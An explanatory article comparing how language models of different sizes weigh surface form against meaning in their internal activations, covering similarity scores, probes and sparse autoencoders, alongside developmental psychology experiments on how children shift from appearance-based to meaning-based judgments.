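# Do larger AI models rely less on surface features and more on meaning in their internal representations?

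## What surface-based and meaning-based representations are, and what counts as a shift

Language and image models convert each input into lists of numbers and compute their output from those numbers. Two inputs can have similar numbers because they look alike (for instance, they share words) or because they mean the same thing. Researchers in machine learning and cognitive science study whether meaning accounts for more of this similarity as models grow. Some compare such a change to one psychologists have described in children.

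A surface feature is a property of an input's form, such as its words, spelling, script, colour or texture, that can change while the meaning stays the same. A meaning-based representation is an internal state that stays similar when the form changes but the meaning does not, and differs when the meaning changes but the form does not. Both conditions are necessary. For example, a model that gave every sentence the same internal state would meet the first condition without representing any meaning.

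### From text or image to activations

A language model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A table supplies a starting list of numbers, an embedding, for each token. The lists then pass through the model's layers, its successive processing steps. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has two parts. Attention carries information from one token's position to another's, and a small network (a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP) reworks the numbers at each position separately. Each part adds its result to the running list, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out in their survey of research on model internals:

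activation at layer ℓ = activation at layer ℓ−1 + attention output + MLP output

An activation is the list of numbers a model computes at one layer for one input. The model uses the final activation to compute a probability for every possible next token.

The token "bank" starts from the same embedding in "the muddy bank" and "the savings bank" because the embedding table has only one entry for it. Its activations in the two phrases can differ only after attention brings in information from "muddy" or "savings". To get one activation for a whole sentence, researchers usually take the activation at the last token or average the activations over all tokens.

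Images enter in much the same way. In Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, a separate network called a vision encoder turns a picture into 256 lists of numbers, which the language model processes like tokens, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025).

Model size is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training and then applies to every input. Published counts include the embedding table. In the smallest Gemma 3 model, 170 million of the 270 million parameters are embeddings and the other 100 million are in the layers, according to Google's *Introducing Gemma 3 270M*. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023), which presents a suite of models built for research, recommends leaving embeddings out of the count. Going by the parameter counts in their names, the largest Pythia model (12 billion) is about 170 times the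 size of the smallest (70 million), but without embeddings it is about 600 times the size.

### A worked example

Distinguishing form from meaning requires sentences that vary one while keeping the other fixed. The table below compares three invented sentences with "The physician phoned the lawyer". It also gives made-up three-number activations for two imaginary models. Real activations are far longer, from 512 numbers in the smallest Pythia model to 5,120 in the largest.

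| Sentence | Words | Meaning | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The physician phoned the lawyer. | (reference) | (reference) | (2, 2, 1) | (2, 2, 1) |
| The doctor called the attorney. | different | same | (2, −1, 2) | (1, 2, 2) |
| The lawyer phoned the physician. | same | different | (2, 1, 2) | (2, 2, −1) |
| Rain flooded a cellar. | different | different | (1, −2, 2) | (1, −2, 2) |

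The usual measure of likeness between two activations is cosine similarity. One multiplies the lists number by number, adds up the products, and divides by the lengths of both lists:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Every list in the table has length 3 (for example, √(2² + 2² + 1²) = 3), so the divisor, which is the product of the two lengths, is always 9.

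In model A, the pair with the same meaning and different words has a similarity of (4 − 2 + 2)/9 = 4/9, or 0.44. The pair with the same words and a different meaning has a similarity of (4 + 2 + 2)/9 = 8/9, or 0.89. The score is the first figure minus the second, or −4/9, so shared words bring sentences closer together than shared meaning does. In model B, the similarities are 8/9 and 7/9, and the score is +1/9. If B were simply a larger version of A, the rise from −4/9 to +1/9 would be a shift from form towards meaning on this measure. Model B still places the reversed sentence very close to the original, so a model can have a positive score and still be very sensitive to words.

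The plain difference has a defect. Suppose all of model A's activations share a large common component, say an extra 10 in the first position. The similarities become 0.97 and 0.99 and the score shrinks to −0.03, although nothing about how the sentences differ from one another has changed. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, used a formula that largely corrects for this. They applied the same fourfold design to single words in context, such as "bank" in its two senses, and divided the difference by the full range of similarity:

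(same word, different meaning − different word, same meaning) / (same word, same meaning − different word, different meaning)

The sign is reversed here, so a positive value means form contributes more. For model A the ratio is (0.89 − 0.44)/(1 − 0) = 0.44, or 0.43 with the common component added. Ait Hou and Hwa measured nine real models, and the ratio was positive in all of them.

### Linear probes and sparse autoencoders

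Similarity compares whole activations, while a linear probe looks for one property at a time. The probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each number in an activation by a weight, adds up the results with a constant, and predicts the property from the total. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the method to study what each layer contributes. For model A, take the property "the physician phoned the lawyer, in whatever words". The weights (5, −1, −2) and the constant −5.5 give +0.5 and +1.5 for the two sentences with this meaning, and −0.5 and −2.5 for the two without it. The probe classifies all four correctly, even though words outweigh meaning in this model. This is weak evidence, because such a rule can split any four points in three dimensions, however they are labelled, unless they lie in one plane. Researchers therefore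 test probes on fresh examples and also train them on randomly assigned labels, and Barez and colleagues recommend reporting the gap between real and random accuracy. These checks matter when comparing models of different sizes, because a probe on a larger model usually has more weights to fit.

Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder without choosing a property in advance. It is a second, smaller tool trained on a model's activations. An encoder turns each activation into a much longer list that is nearly all zeros, and a decoder rebuilds the original from that list. An activation of 512 numbers might become a list of 4,096 with only 32 active. In the standard version, training minimises the squared error of the rebuilt activation plus a penalty on the total activity in the long list. Researchers call the units of the long list features (a different use of the word from "surface feature")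 and name each one by looking at the inputs that activate it most. Many of these names make sense to people, but they can mislead. Ait Hou and Hwa found a feature with an automatic label about intensifying adjectives that responded alike to both senses of 232 different words. A feature's absence from one model's list also doesn't show that the model lacks the information, because the way the autoencoder is trained affects which features appear. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) surveyed 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* and concluded that differences in assumptions, goals and settings make it hard to say how well the method works.

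### Three claims that "shift" can make

When a researcher reports that larger models shift from form to meaning, the report may concern readability, dominance or dependence.

Readability means that meaning can be recovered from the activations, and the usual evidence is a probe that succeeds on fresh examples. Readability is the weakest of the three claims. The information may be left over from earlier processing and unused by later steps, or the probe may have picked up something that only correlates with the meaning, such as how common the words are.

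Dominance means that meaning accounts for more of the variation among activations than form does. The similarity score measures something close to this, and model A shows that meaning can be readable without being dominant. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a real case, in which a small network learned to report two yes-or-no properties of its input, one easy (a linear function of the input) and one hard (a highly nonlinear function). The network reported both perfectly on new inputs. Yet in the last layer before the output, the easy property explained over 50% of the variation and the hard one only about 5%. This was partly because the network learned the easy property first, and properties learned earlier tend to take up more of a network's activations. If shared wording is easier to learn than shared meaning, wording could dominate the activations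 of a model that handles meaning without error.

*Computation Over Geometry* (Deng, 2026) raises a related problem for any score that compares two separately processed sentences. Deng matched paraphrase and non-paraphrase pairs for the number of words they shared. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, cosine similarity separated the two kinds of pair at 0.56 in one 7-billion-parameter model. A linear probe on the same model reached 0.94 when both sentences were in a single input. The model could compute whether two sentences meant the same thing, but the distance between their separate activations barely reflected this. Poor separation by cosine similarity is therefore poor evidence that a model cannot tell meanings apart.

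Dependence means that the model's output changes with meaning and stays put when only form changes. One can test it from outside by rewording a question and comparing the answers, though this does not locate the cause in any particular activation. Testing it from inside takes an intervention. In amnesic probing, researchers find the direction a probe relies on, remove that component from the activation, and let the model continue:

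new activation = h − ((h · w) / |w|²) w

Here h is the activation and w is the list of probe weights. For the first sentence in model A, the operation turns (2, 2, 1) into (1, 2.2, 1.4). After the operation, the probe gives the same reading for every sentence. If the model's answers then get worse, that is evidence that the removed information mattered, although the removal may also have damaged neighbouring information. If the answers do not get worse, the information may still matter, because the model may also carry it somewhere else.

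Lampinen and colleagues count a pattern of activity as a representation only if one can reliably decode the information from it and if changing the pattern changes behaviour in the expected way. Many published comparisons between models of different sizes measure only whether information can be decoded or how similar the patterns are, without testing the effect on behaviour. It is worth checking which of these a study measured before accepting a general claim about "meaning".

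### Size, training and depth

Representations could shift from surface features to meaning as models get larger, as a model trains for longer, or from earlier to later layers within a model. These are separate comparisons, and a shift in one is not evidence of a shift in another.

Changes across a model's layers are the easiest to confuse with other kinds of shift. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) found that, within a single finished model, word identity is prominent in early layers and weaker in later ones. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) found that representations of paraphrases grow more alike towards the middle layers. The progression is not steady, since *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) found that word identity was hardest to read at mid-depth and then partly recovered. Depth also complicates comparisons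 between models of different sizes. Layer 6 is the last layer of the smallest Pythia model but only a sixth of the way through the largest, which has 36 layers. Researchers therefore compare layers at the same relative depth, or each model's best layer, and the two methods may give different results.

The amount of training is harder to separate from size, because developers usually give larger models more text. The Chinchilla rule, named after a model with 70 billion parameters, recommends doubling the training text whenever the model doubles in size, or about 20 tokens per parameter. Recent models go far beyond this. Llama 3 70B reportedly had more than ten times the recommended amount, according to *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024). Training data also doesn't always increase with size within one family. Google's *gemma 3 270m* model card lists 6 trillion training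 tokens for the 270-million-parameter model, 2 trillion for the 1-billion, 4 trillion for the 4-billion, 12 trillion for the 12-billion and 14 trillion for the 27-billion. The Gemma 3 models also learned partly by imitating the predictions of another model, a method called distillation, so some of a small model's abilities may come from that other model. Comparisons across families add differences in design, vocabulary and choice of text. *DevBench* (2024), a set of language-learning tests for models and people, reports separate correlations for parameter count and number of training images, but these cannot isolate the effect of size if the larger models also saw more images.

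The Pythia suite avoids most of these problems. Biderman and colleagues trained models of eight sizes on the same text in the same order, about 300 billion tokens each, and saved 154 checkpoints (copies of the model from partway through training) of each. Researchers can compare sizes at the same checkpoint to vary only size, or compare checkpoints of one model to vary only the amount of training. But larger models tend to learn more from the same text. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) cites research in which how well a model predicted its training text was a better guide to its abilities than its parameter count. A larger model that looks more meaning-based after equal training might therefore only be at a later stage of the same learning process as the smaller one.

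A child who moves from judging words by typical features to judging them by defining ones is a single learner changing over time. This is more like one model during training than a series of separate, finished models. Yet most research studies only finished models and compares them with adults, according to *The potential -- and the pitfalls -- of using pre-trained language models* (2025). Where a model's learning curve does resemble a child's, the resemblance is only a correlation, and *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) calls for experiments that alter the training and check whether development changes as predicted.

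## Experiments on how children define words and match things

Most of the evidence that children shift from relying on appearance to relying on meaning comes from tasks in which the two lead to different answers. Researchers compare which answers younger and older children choose.

### Stories about typical and defining features

In 1984, the psychologists Frank Keil and Nancy Batterman described the characteristic-to-defining shift, in which children go from using typical features to using defining features to judge whether a word applies. *Logical word learning* (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2021) summarises the method, which uses contrasting stories. For the word "grandpa", one story is about a nice old man who is not related to the child. He has the typical features of a grandfather but lacks the defining one. The other story is about the evil father of one of the child's parents, who has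 the defining feature but isn't typical. The experimenter asks whether each man could be a grandpa.

Children with a mean age of 5 years 7 months accepted the nice stranger more readily than children with a mean age of 9 years 9 months did. The older children accepted the evil father more readily, although some still made mistakes. Similarly, younger children tend to think of a taxi as a yellow car with checkered signs and of a robber as someone mean, while older children look for a car that people can hire and a person who takes things.

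Typical features are not always surface features. The checkered sign on a taxi is visible, but a grandfather's niceness is part of the story's content. A child who calls the nice stranger a grandpa has understood the sentences but applied the wrong test for the word. For words like this, children move from one kind of meaning to another, so the parallel with a language model that groups sentences by shared wording is looser than it first appears.

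### Animals and objects made to look like something else

In *Concepts, kinds, and cognitive development* (1989), Keil extended the work to natural kinds, which are categories that exist without human design, such as animals, plants and minerals. These have no simple definition like "parent's father", so the studies tested whether children look past appearance to something like biology. In the discovery studies, an animal looked and behaved like one kind, and the child then learned that it had the insides and parents of another. In the transformation studies, the child knew from the start what the animal was and heard how doctors had changed its appearance.

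*Children's and adults' ability to generalize properties to novel objects* (Asplin, 1998) describes the transformation method and repeats it. In one story, the child sees a picture of a raccoon and hears that doctors shaved and dyed its fur, bleached a white stripe down its back and put a sac of smelly liquid in its body. A second picture shows the result, which looks like a skunk. The experimenter asks which animal it is now. The answer scores 1 if the child thinks it has become a skunk, 2 if the child is unsure, and 3 if the child thinks it is still a raccoon. Other stories apply similar changes to artefacts (objects people make), such as a coffeepot that is turned into a bird feeder.

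Asplin estimated average scores from Keil's graphs. For animals and other natural kinds, they rose from 1.75 at 5 years 8 months to 2.5 at 7 years 6 months and 2.8 at 9 years 9 months. For artefacts, they were 1.4, 1.2 and 1.3 at the same ages. The artefacts serve as a control, because if older children had simply become more reluctant to say that anything changes its identity, their artefact scores would have risen too, but they stayed low. Most adults would agree with the children that a coffeepot that now works as a bird feeder has become one.

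Asplin repeated the experiment with 15 seven-year-olds, 15 ten-year-olds and 15 adults, and found the same pattern but a much smaller effect. Their final answers for familiar natural kinds averaged 1.02, 1.35 and 1.78 respectively, and every answer for artefacts was a 1. Even the adults' average for natural kinds was well below that of Keil's nine-year-olds, and below the midpoint of the scale.

Differences between the interviews probably explain much of this gap. Keil's interviewers knew what the study was meant to show and talked with the children freely. They challenged answers with questions beginning "Even though" and often told the child what kind of babies or parents the animal had. Asplin's interviewer did not know the hypotheses, followed a fixed script and accepted the first simple answer. Asplin suggests that the freer interview made children think harder and may also have steered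 them towards the expected answer. The size of the shift therefore depends heavily on how children are questioned, so a single figure from either study would be a poor standard for judging a model.

The wording of the question also mattered. When Asplin asked what kind of babies the altered animal would have, or what would grow from the seeds of an altered plant, the averages for familiar kinds were 1.48, 1.73 and 2.27, higher at every age than the scores for identity. The difference between ages was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). Eight people, four of them adults, consistently said that the animal or plant had become the new kind but would have offspring of the old one, so a person can evidently know the biology and still name the animal by its looks.

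People's reasons changed more clearly with age than their answers did. Each age group gave between 210 and 220 justifications. Justifications based on appearance fell from 168 among the seven-year-olds to 140 among the ten-year-olds and 119 among the adults. Biological justifications, such as that the outside had changed but the inside had not, rose from 1 to 24 to 46. Adults still appealed to appearance more than twice as often as to biology.

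Asplin also included living things that the participants had probably never heard of, such as the hoatzin, a tropical bird that doctors in the story made to look like a goose. Scores for these did not differ significantly from scores for familiar kinds. This suggests people have a general belief that surgery doesn't change what kind of living thing something is, rather than learning this separately for each species. The evidence is limited because many scores were at the bottom of the scale, where a difference would be hard to see.

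Despite these results, Keil argued that even very young children have a framework of categories and causal beliefs that lets them understand kinds at a deeper level. On this view, a five-year-old who calls the altered raccoon a skunk has some idea that animals have a hidden nature but knows too little biology to apply it to this case.

### Matching by appearance or by relation

Researchers have also studied what children treat as similar. The psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed a relational shift, in which children go from matching things by shared appearance to matching them by shared relations. Appearance here means properties of each object by itself, such as being round or soft. Relations are what objects do to one another or how they are connected, so objects that look nothing alike can still match.

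In *Metaphor as Structure Mapping*, Gentner (1990) tested this with a pretend quiz show. The experimenter asked, "How is a cloud like a sponge?" and two stuffed toys each gave an answer. One toy said that both are soft and fluffy, and the other gave a relational answer, that both hold water. The child gave a token to the toy with the better answer. Children aged 4 to 5 chose the relational answer 61% of the time, children aged 7 to 8 chose it 69% of the time, and adults, who did the task in writing, chose it 89% of the time. Each group had 18 people.

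All three groups chose relational answers more often than chance, so even the youngest children had a slight preference for relations. That preference grew stronger with age, and it grew more after the age of eight than before. On two comparisons with no good relational answer, such as "A snake is like a hose", every age group preferred the appearance answer, so it is unlikely that older participants simply chose whichever answer sounded more abstract.

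In an earlier experiment in the same report, people had to explain the comparisons themselves. The relational content of their explanations increased from 5- to 6-year-olds to 9- to 10-year-olds to adults, while the amount of appearance content stayed constant. Children kept noticing what things looked like and added relations as they got older.

*Language and the career of similarity* (Gentner and Rattermann, 1991) describes a story task that has nothing to do with style, which makes it less likely that older participants had only learned what makes a clever metaphor. Children learned a story and then retold the same plot with different animals. Six-year-olds did well when a chipmunk replaced the story's squirrel and badly when a moose did. Telling them the moral that tied the plot together made no difference. Resemblance also affected nine-year-olds, but once they knew the moral, they could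 retell the story accurately with any animal.

Results that Usha Goswami and Ann Brown reported in 1989 seemed to contradict the relational shift. They gave children aged 3, 4 and 6 picture analogies based on familiar changes such as cutting and burning. One might be "apple is to cut apple as bread is to what?" The children often chose correctly and rarely picked the picture meant to match by appearance. Rattermann and Gentner replied in *More evidence for a relational shift in the development of analogy* (1998). They had people rate how similar Goswami and Brown's pictures were and found that the set contained no true appearance match, so the children had hardly been tempted to choose by appearance. When a closer appearance match was included, four- and five-year-olds made many appearance errors, which became rarer with age as correct answers increased.

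The framing of a task also affects how children match things. Goddu, Lombrozo and Gopnik (2019), in *Transformations and transfer*, ran four experiments with 168 three- and four-year-olds and found them surprisingly good at relational reasoning when the task was about causes. In earlier studies without a causal setting, children of this age usually chose the matching object. A child who prefers to match by appearance in one task may therefore still be able to represent the relation.

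### Thematic and taxonomic matches

A carrot goes with a rabbit because rabbits eat carrots, and it goes with a tomato because both are vegetables. The first match is thematic (the two things have related roles in an event or place) and the second is taxonomic (they belong to the same category). For many years, developmental psychologists believed that children start with thematic matches and move to taxonomic ones. They reasoned that a child can see a rabbit eating a carrot, whereas "vegetable" is an abstract idea.

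*Development of Conceptual Flexibility in Intuitive Biology* (Betz and Coley, 2020) reviews two kinds of evidence against this account. First, young children readily use taxonomic relations. Preschoolers, for instance, expect a new word to cover things of the same category, not things that merely go together. Second, adults continue to use thematic relations. They often prefer to pair a sheep with wool rather than with a goat, and experts on plants and animals rely on thematic groupings more than novices do.

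Betz and Coley's own studies, with 452 children aged 6 to 10 in New England, found almost the opposite change. In the first study, 103 children sorted 15 drawings of plants and animals that could be grouped either by category or by shared habitat. In the second, another group sorted the pictures twice. The first sort showed which relation came to mind most easily, and the second showed whether the child could also use another. Children sorted by category first far more often than by habitat. Older children and those from more rural areas were better able to sort by habitat and to switch between the two. Children who explored nature on their own were also more likely to think of habitat first.

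Even if the old account were correct, it would not describe a move from surface to meaning. Matching a rabbit with a carrot thematically depends on knowing that rabbits eat carrots, which a carrot's appearance does not reveal. Taxonomic matches, however, often look alike. A lion and a lynx are both cats and look similar, so a child who puts them together may be going by category, looks or both. The same problem arises in the dispute about inference from category labels described in *Inductive generalization with familiar categories* (Godwin and Fisher, 2015). Scoring a model for preferring taxonomic over thematic matches therefore compares two kinds of meaning, and may reward sensitivity to appearance.

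### Growing knowledge or growing mental capacity

Psychologists have offered two main kinds of explanation for the shifts that hold up. The first is that children start using the relevant relations once they have learned enough about a subject to know them. For example, a child who does not know that sponges soak up water can only say that a sponge is soft.

The second kind of explanation is based on general abilities that develop with age. One is working memory, the ability to keep information in mind while using it. To match two situations by their relations, a child has to keep in mind several objects and the connections between them, whereas matching by appearance requires only the two objects. Another is inhibition, the ability to hold back a tempting response. A six-year-old may understand the squirrel's part in the story and still be unable to ignore that the new character is a moose.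 In an older version of this explanation, Jean Piaget tied relational matching to a late stage of intellectual development that children reach at about the same time in all subject areas.

Gentner and Rattermann pointed out that relational matching should appear at roughly the same age in every subject if a general stage is responsible, but earlier in the subjects children know best if knowledge is responsible.

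The ages turn out to vary widely:

- At two, children could choose the right tool for pulling a toy closer after experience with a similar tool, in work by Ann Brown that Gentner and Rattermann describe.
- Between 2 years 7 months and 3 years 1 month, children learn to find a toy in a furnished room after seeing where its miniature twin is in a model of the room, or the reverse. The younger children succeed only if the two rooms are identical, according to work by Judy DeLoache that Gentner cites.
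- At four, children could say where a tree's knee would be if it had one. They were as accurate as adults, even with the tree upside down.
- In adolescence, people go through some of the same steps with analogies between analogies that younger children go through with simple ones.

This is hard to reconcile with a single change of stage, but the tasks differ in difficulty as well as in subject. Gentner and Rattermann also note that in many of the tasks with familiar material, the relational match partly resembled the original, so children could have succeeded by matching appearance. The corrected version of Goswami and Brown's analogies avoids that problem, and children who knew more about the causal relations involved also did better on it. An experiment that taught the relations to some children and not to others would give stronger evidence than this correlation.

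Comparisons within one child are more informative, because the child has the same working memory for every word. Mollica and Piantadosi note that children at a single age judge some words by typical features and others by defining ones. A general change of stage would change how children judge all words at the same time. They add that adults also rely more on remembered examples in unfamiliar subjects and more on rules in familiar ones, a difference that immaturity wouldn't explain.

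Yuile, Kueser and colleagues (2025) used the same logic with toddlers in *Lexical Leveraging in Novel Word Learning*. They taught 135 two-year-olds the names of unfamiliar animals (such as a tapir), drinks, fruits and vehicles, then tracked whether the children looked at the right picture on hearing each name. They also worked out which of the four categories each child already knew more words for. Children learned new names better in those categories, even after the researchers accounted for how many perceptual features each item had. Only toddlers with small vocabularies got extra help from such features. The children were all about the same age, so age cannot explain the difference between those with small and large vocabularies, although children who learn words quickly may differ in other ways. Yuile and colleagues note that a proper test of a shift would follow the same children over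 time.

The knowledge explanation has a gap, which Gentner acknowledged. It has to assume that in every subject, children pick up relations more slowly than appearances, and it does not say why. Mollica and Piantadosi's computer model suggests a reason. The model learns family words from examples of people whom the word applies to. It builds possible definitions out of simple parts such as "parent of" and "female", and gives each a probability by Bayes' rule:

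P(definition | examples) ∝ P(definition) × P(examples | definition)

The first term on the right is larger for simpler definitions, and the second is larger for definitions that fit the examples and cover few other people. For "uncle", the model's definition at first includes everyone in the parents' generation. By 14 examples it includes only the men of that generation, and at about 45 it works in any family.

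To see whether typical features would compete with these definitions, Mollica and Piantadosi asked four people to draw their family trees and describe each relative with adjectives, then added the adjectives to the model's possible definitions. In one family, after three examples of "grandma", the leading definitions were "outgoing" and "nosy", at about 28% probability each. By the thirteenth example, "parent's parent" led with 29%, followed by "female parent's parent" with 27% and "outgoing" with 22%. Every word they tested showed this kind of change.

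The model could use relations from the start and its method of learning stayed the same, so the shift did not come from maturation. It used adjectives at first because they are simple and happened to fit the first few examples, then dropped them when further examples contradicted them. If a typical feature picked out exactly the right people, the model would keep using it, which may be why only some subjects show the shift. The result shows that the shift does not require a change of stage, but it cannot show that children learn this way. The model remembers its examples perfectly and starts with the concept of a parent, which a child has to acquire.

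Gentner (1995) reached a similar conclusion from another simulation, which used the same comparison process for children and adults and varied only the knowledge it worked on. Working memory and inhibition may still matter. Familiar relations are probably easier to keep in mind, so limited memory could cause children to succeed first in the subjects they know best. The evidence is stronger against a single stage that changes everything at once than against a gradual growth in capacity that works together with knowledge.

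The distinction affects which models should be compared. Accumulating knowledge is more like training one model for longer, while growing working memory is more like increasing model size, though parameter count is only a rough analogue of memory capacity.

The table gives the main results. The scales differ, so the sizes of the changes are not comparable from row to row.

| Task | Ages | Change | Described by |
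|---|---|---|---|
| Judging stories about words such as "grandpa" | about 5½ and 9¾ | Older children accept defining features more and typical features less | Mollica and Piantadosi |
| Identity of altered natural kinds, free interview (1 = changed, 3 = same) | 5¾ to 9¾ | 1.75 → 2.5 → 2.8 | Asplin, from Keil's graphs |
| Identity of altered artefacts, free interview | 5¾ to 9¾ | 1.4 → 1.2 → 1.3 | Asplin, from Keil's graphs |
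| Identity of altered familiar natural kinds, fixed script | 7, 10, adult | 1.02 → 1.35 → 1.78 | Asplin |
| Offspring of altered familiar natural kinds, fixed script | 7, 10, adult | 1.48 → 1.73 → 2.27 | Asplin |
| Choosing a relational over an appearance answer | 4–5, 7–8, adult | 61% → 69% → 89% | Gentner |
| Retelling a plot with new characters | 6 and 9 | Knowing the moral helps only the older children | Gentner and Rattermann |
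| Sorting living things by category or habitat | 6 to 10 | Category is the usual first choice; ability to sort by habitat grows with age | Betz and Coley |

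## Experiments on what children infer and remember

Asplin's questions about offspring showed that what people call a thing can differ from what they expect of it. Psychologists study these expectations with induction tasks. A child learns a hidden property of one thing, such as how it breathes, then chooses which other thing shares it, one that looks similar or one of the same kind.

### Inferring from kind or from looks

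In *Categories and induction in young children*, Gelman and Markman (1986) showed 4-year-olds 20 sets of three pictures. One set had a tropical fish, a dolphin, and a shark that looked like the dolphin. The experimenter called the tropical fish and the shark "fish" and the dolphin "dolphin". She said that the tropical fish stays underwater to breathe and the dolphin pops above the water, then asked how the shark breathes. Children would answer like the tropical fish if they went by kind, or like the dolphin if they went by looks.

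The 19 children answered by kind 68% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Seven did so consistently, and none consistently went by looks. Undergraduates, who answered harder questions about the same kinds of picture, went by kind 86% of the time. Other 4-year-olds who heard only the final question got 53% right, so children of this age did not already know the answers. When the experimenter called the shark a dolphin, so that name and looks agreed, a third group of children chose the matching answer 88% of the time. The difference between 88% and 68% measures how much looks still influenced the children.

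The children's answers also depended on the property. For properties that follow from appearance, such as weight, another group chose by kind only 49% of the time, but individual children differed widely. Of 20 children, four consistently went by looks and four consistently went by kind, even where this made no sense. Some said a large fish weighs the same as a little one because both are fish.

A difference between the tasks may explain why these 4-year-olds seem more advanced than the 5-year-olds who thought Keil's altered raccoon was a skunk. The children in Keil's study had to decide whether appearance or biology determines what an animal is. Gelman and Markman's experimenter told the children what each thing was, and they only had to use that information. Children can apparently reason from a category before they can work out for themselves what belongs in it.

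### Whether a shared name is a surface feature

The tropical fish and the shark had the same name as well as being the same kind. The sound of a word is a surface feature, so the children may have been matching sounds. Vladimir Sloutsky and Anna Fisher made this argument in *Induction and Categorization in Young Children* (2004). In their model, SINC (for similarity, induction, naming and categorization), a shared name is one more way in which two things are alike:

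similarity = W^(1−L) × S^(N−k)

N is the number of visual attributes compared, and k is the number that match. S is between 0 and 1, and each mismatched attribute multiplies the similarity by S. L is 1 if the names match and 0 otherwise, and W, also between 0 and 1, is the penalty for a different name. The probability of choosing a picture is its similarity to the target divided by the sum of both pictures' similarities.

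Suppose the look-alike differs from the target in one attribute, the picture of the same kind differs in two, and S is 0.5. Without names, their similarities to the target are 0.5 and 0.25, so the child chooses the look-alike 67% of the time. If W is 0.25 and only the look-alike has a different name, its similarity falls to 0.125. The child then chooses the picture of the same kind 67% of the time, without having a concept of kinds. According to Godwin and Fisher, this type of model reproduced the pattern of Gelman and Markman's results.

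Sloutsky and Fisher also disputed the balance between appearance and kind in the original pictures. Adults had rated the look-alikes as much more similar to the target than the pictures of the same kind (5.49 against 2.46 on a 7-point scale). These ratings did not reliably predict which sets of pictures children answered by kind in the first study. If similarity drove the answers, children should have chosen the look-alikes more often when they were closer to the target. But 20 sets are few for such a test, and children may not judge similarity as adults do.

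One way to separate the two accounts is to give things of the same kind different names. In a later experiment by Gelman and Markman, the experimenter called one animal a "rabbit" and another a "bunny", for example. Children still answered by kind 63% of the time, significantly more than chance. Because 4-year-olds know few synonyms, some pairs were words like "rose" and "flower", so the child also had to know that a rose is a kind of flower.

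Later experiments by Fisher and colleagues, which Godwin and Fisher describe, gave less support to the idea that young children reason by kind. The experimenter said that familiar things were hiding behind identical doors, so the children couldn't compare how the things looked. After learning something about a "sheep", most 4-year-olds were as likely to extend it to a "cow" as to a "lamb". Over half of 5-year-olds and nearly all 6-year-olds chose the lamb.

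The difference between breathing (68%) and weight (49%) is also hard to explain by shared sound alone, because the names matched in both cases and the SINC formula has no term for the property being asked about. W could vary with the question, but the child would then need some understanding of which properties members of a kind share.

### Familiar things with and without names

Godwin and Fisher used pictures of things that preschoolers already recognise, so the experimenter did not need to name them. In each of 14 sets, one picture matched the target in shape and colour, and another showed the same kind of thing but matched in neither. For example, the target might be a bunny, shown with a squirrel that looked like it and a bunny that did not. The experimenter said of the target, "This one has fisp cells inside", and asked which of the other two had them too.

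The 57 children were 3, 4 or 5 years old. The 3-year-olds chose by kind 45% of the time, the 4-year-olds 61% and the 5-year-olds 81%. The 3-year-olds' score did not differ from chance, so they had no clear preference for either kind or looks. Afterwards, the children named the pictures with 87% to 94% accuracy. The 4- and 5-year-olds did not differ significantly in naming, so the 20-point gap between their choices by kind evidently depended on more than recognising the things pictured.

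A second experiment, with 160 other children, tested how names affect children's choices. Some children heard category names, such as "dog" for the target and the other dog, and "cow" for the look-alike. Others heard descriptions, such as "the spotted one" for the target and the look-alike, and "the brown one" for the other dog. The rest heard neither, as in the first experiment. The table gives the percentage of choices based on kind.

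| Condition | Age 3 | Age 4 | Age 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, no names | 45 | 61 | 81 |
| Second experiment, no names | 60 | 55 | 66 |
| Second experiment, category names | 60 | 80 | 79 |
| Second experiment, descriptions | 36 | 32 | 38 |

The first two rows come from the same procedure, but only the first shows the steady rise with age. Godwin and Fisher treat the 3-year-olds' 60% as an anomaly. They may be right, but with about 18 children in each group, the 81% for 5-year-olds could equally be unusually high. So the first experiment alone is not strong evidence for how quickly the change happens.

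At all three ages, descriptions made children more likely to choose the look-alike. "Spotted" does not name a kind, so Godwin and Fisher concluded that much of the effect of a shared word comes from making things seem more alike. A child could also take "the spotted one" as a hint that spots matter to the answer. The child would then be sensibly interpreting what the speaker meant, not responding to the sound of the word.

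The SINC formula allows a rough check, because W should be the factor by which a shared word changes the odds of each choice. For 4-year-olds without names, the odds of choosing the look-alike are 45 to 55, or 0.82. Category names lower them to 20 to 80, or 0.25, which requires a W of 0.31. Descriptions raise them to 68 to 32, or 2.1, which requires a W of 0.39. A single W of about a third fits both results. But for 3-year-olds, category names require a W of 1 (no effect) and descriptions a W of 0.38. Godwin and Fisher suggest that words influence the youngest children only when they match appearance, but the formula doesn't include that condition.

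Children take longer to base inferences on categories that researchers invent. In *When Looks Are Everything*, 4- and 5-year-olds learned new categories of animal-like creatures and used them to classify, but ignored them when making inferences. In studies of this kind, children begin to use the categories for inference at about seven to nine years. The creatures in one such study differed in their ratio of buttons to fingers, as Tarlowski (2018) explains in *Ontological Constraints in Children's Inductive Inferences*. Defenders of early category knowledge reply that a rule like this gives children no reason to expect a category's members to share anything else.

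Prior knowledge also affects what children infer about real categories. Godwin and Fisher describe a study of 6-year-olds in which those who knew a lot about dinosaurs inferred how a dinosaur lived from its type. Children who knew little relied on visible features such as giant legs.

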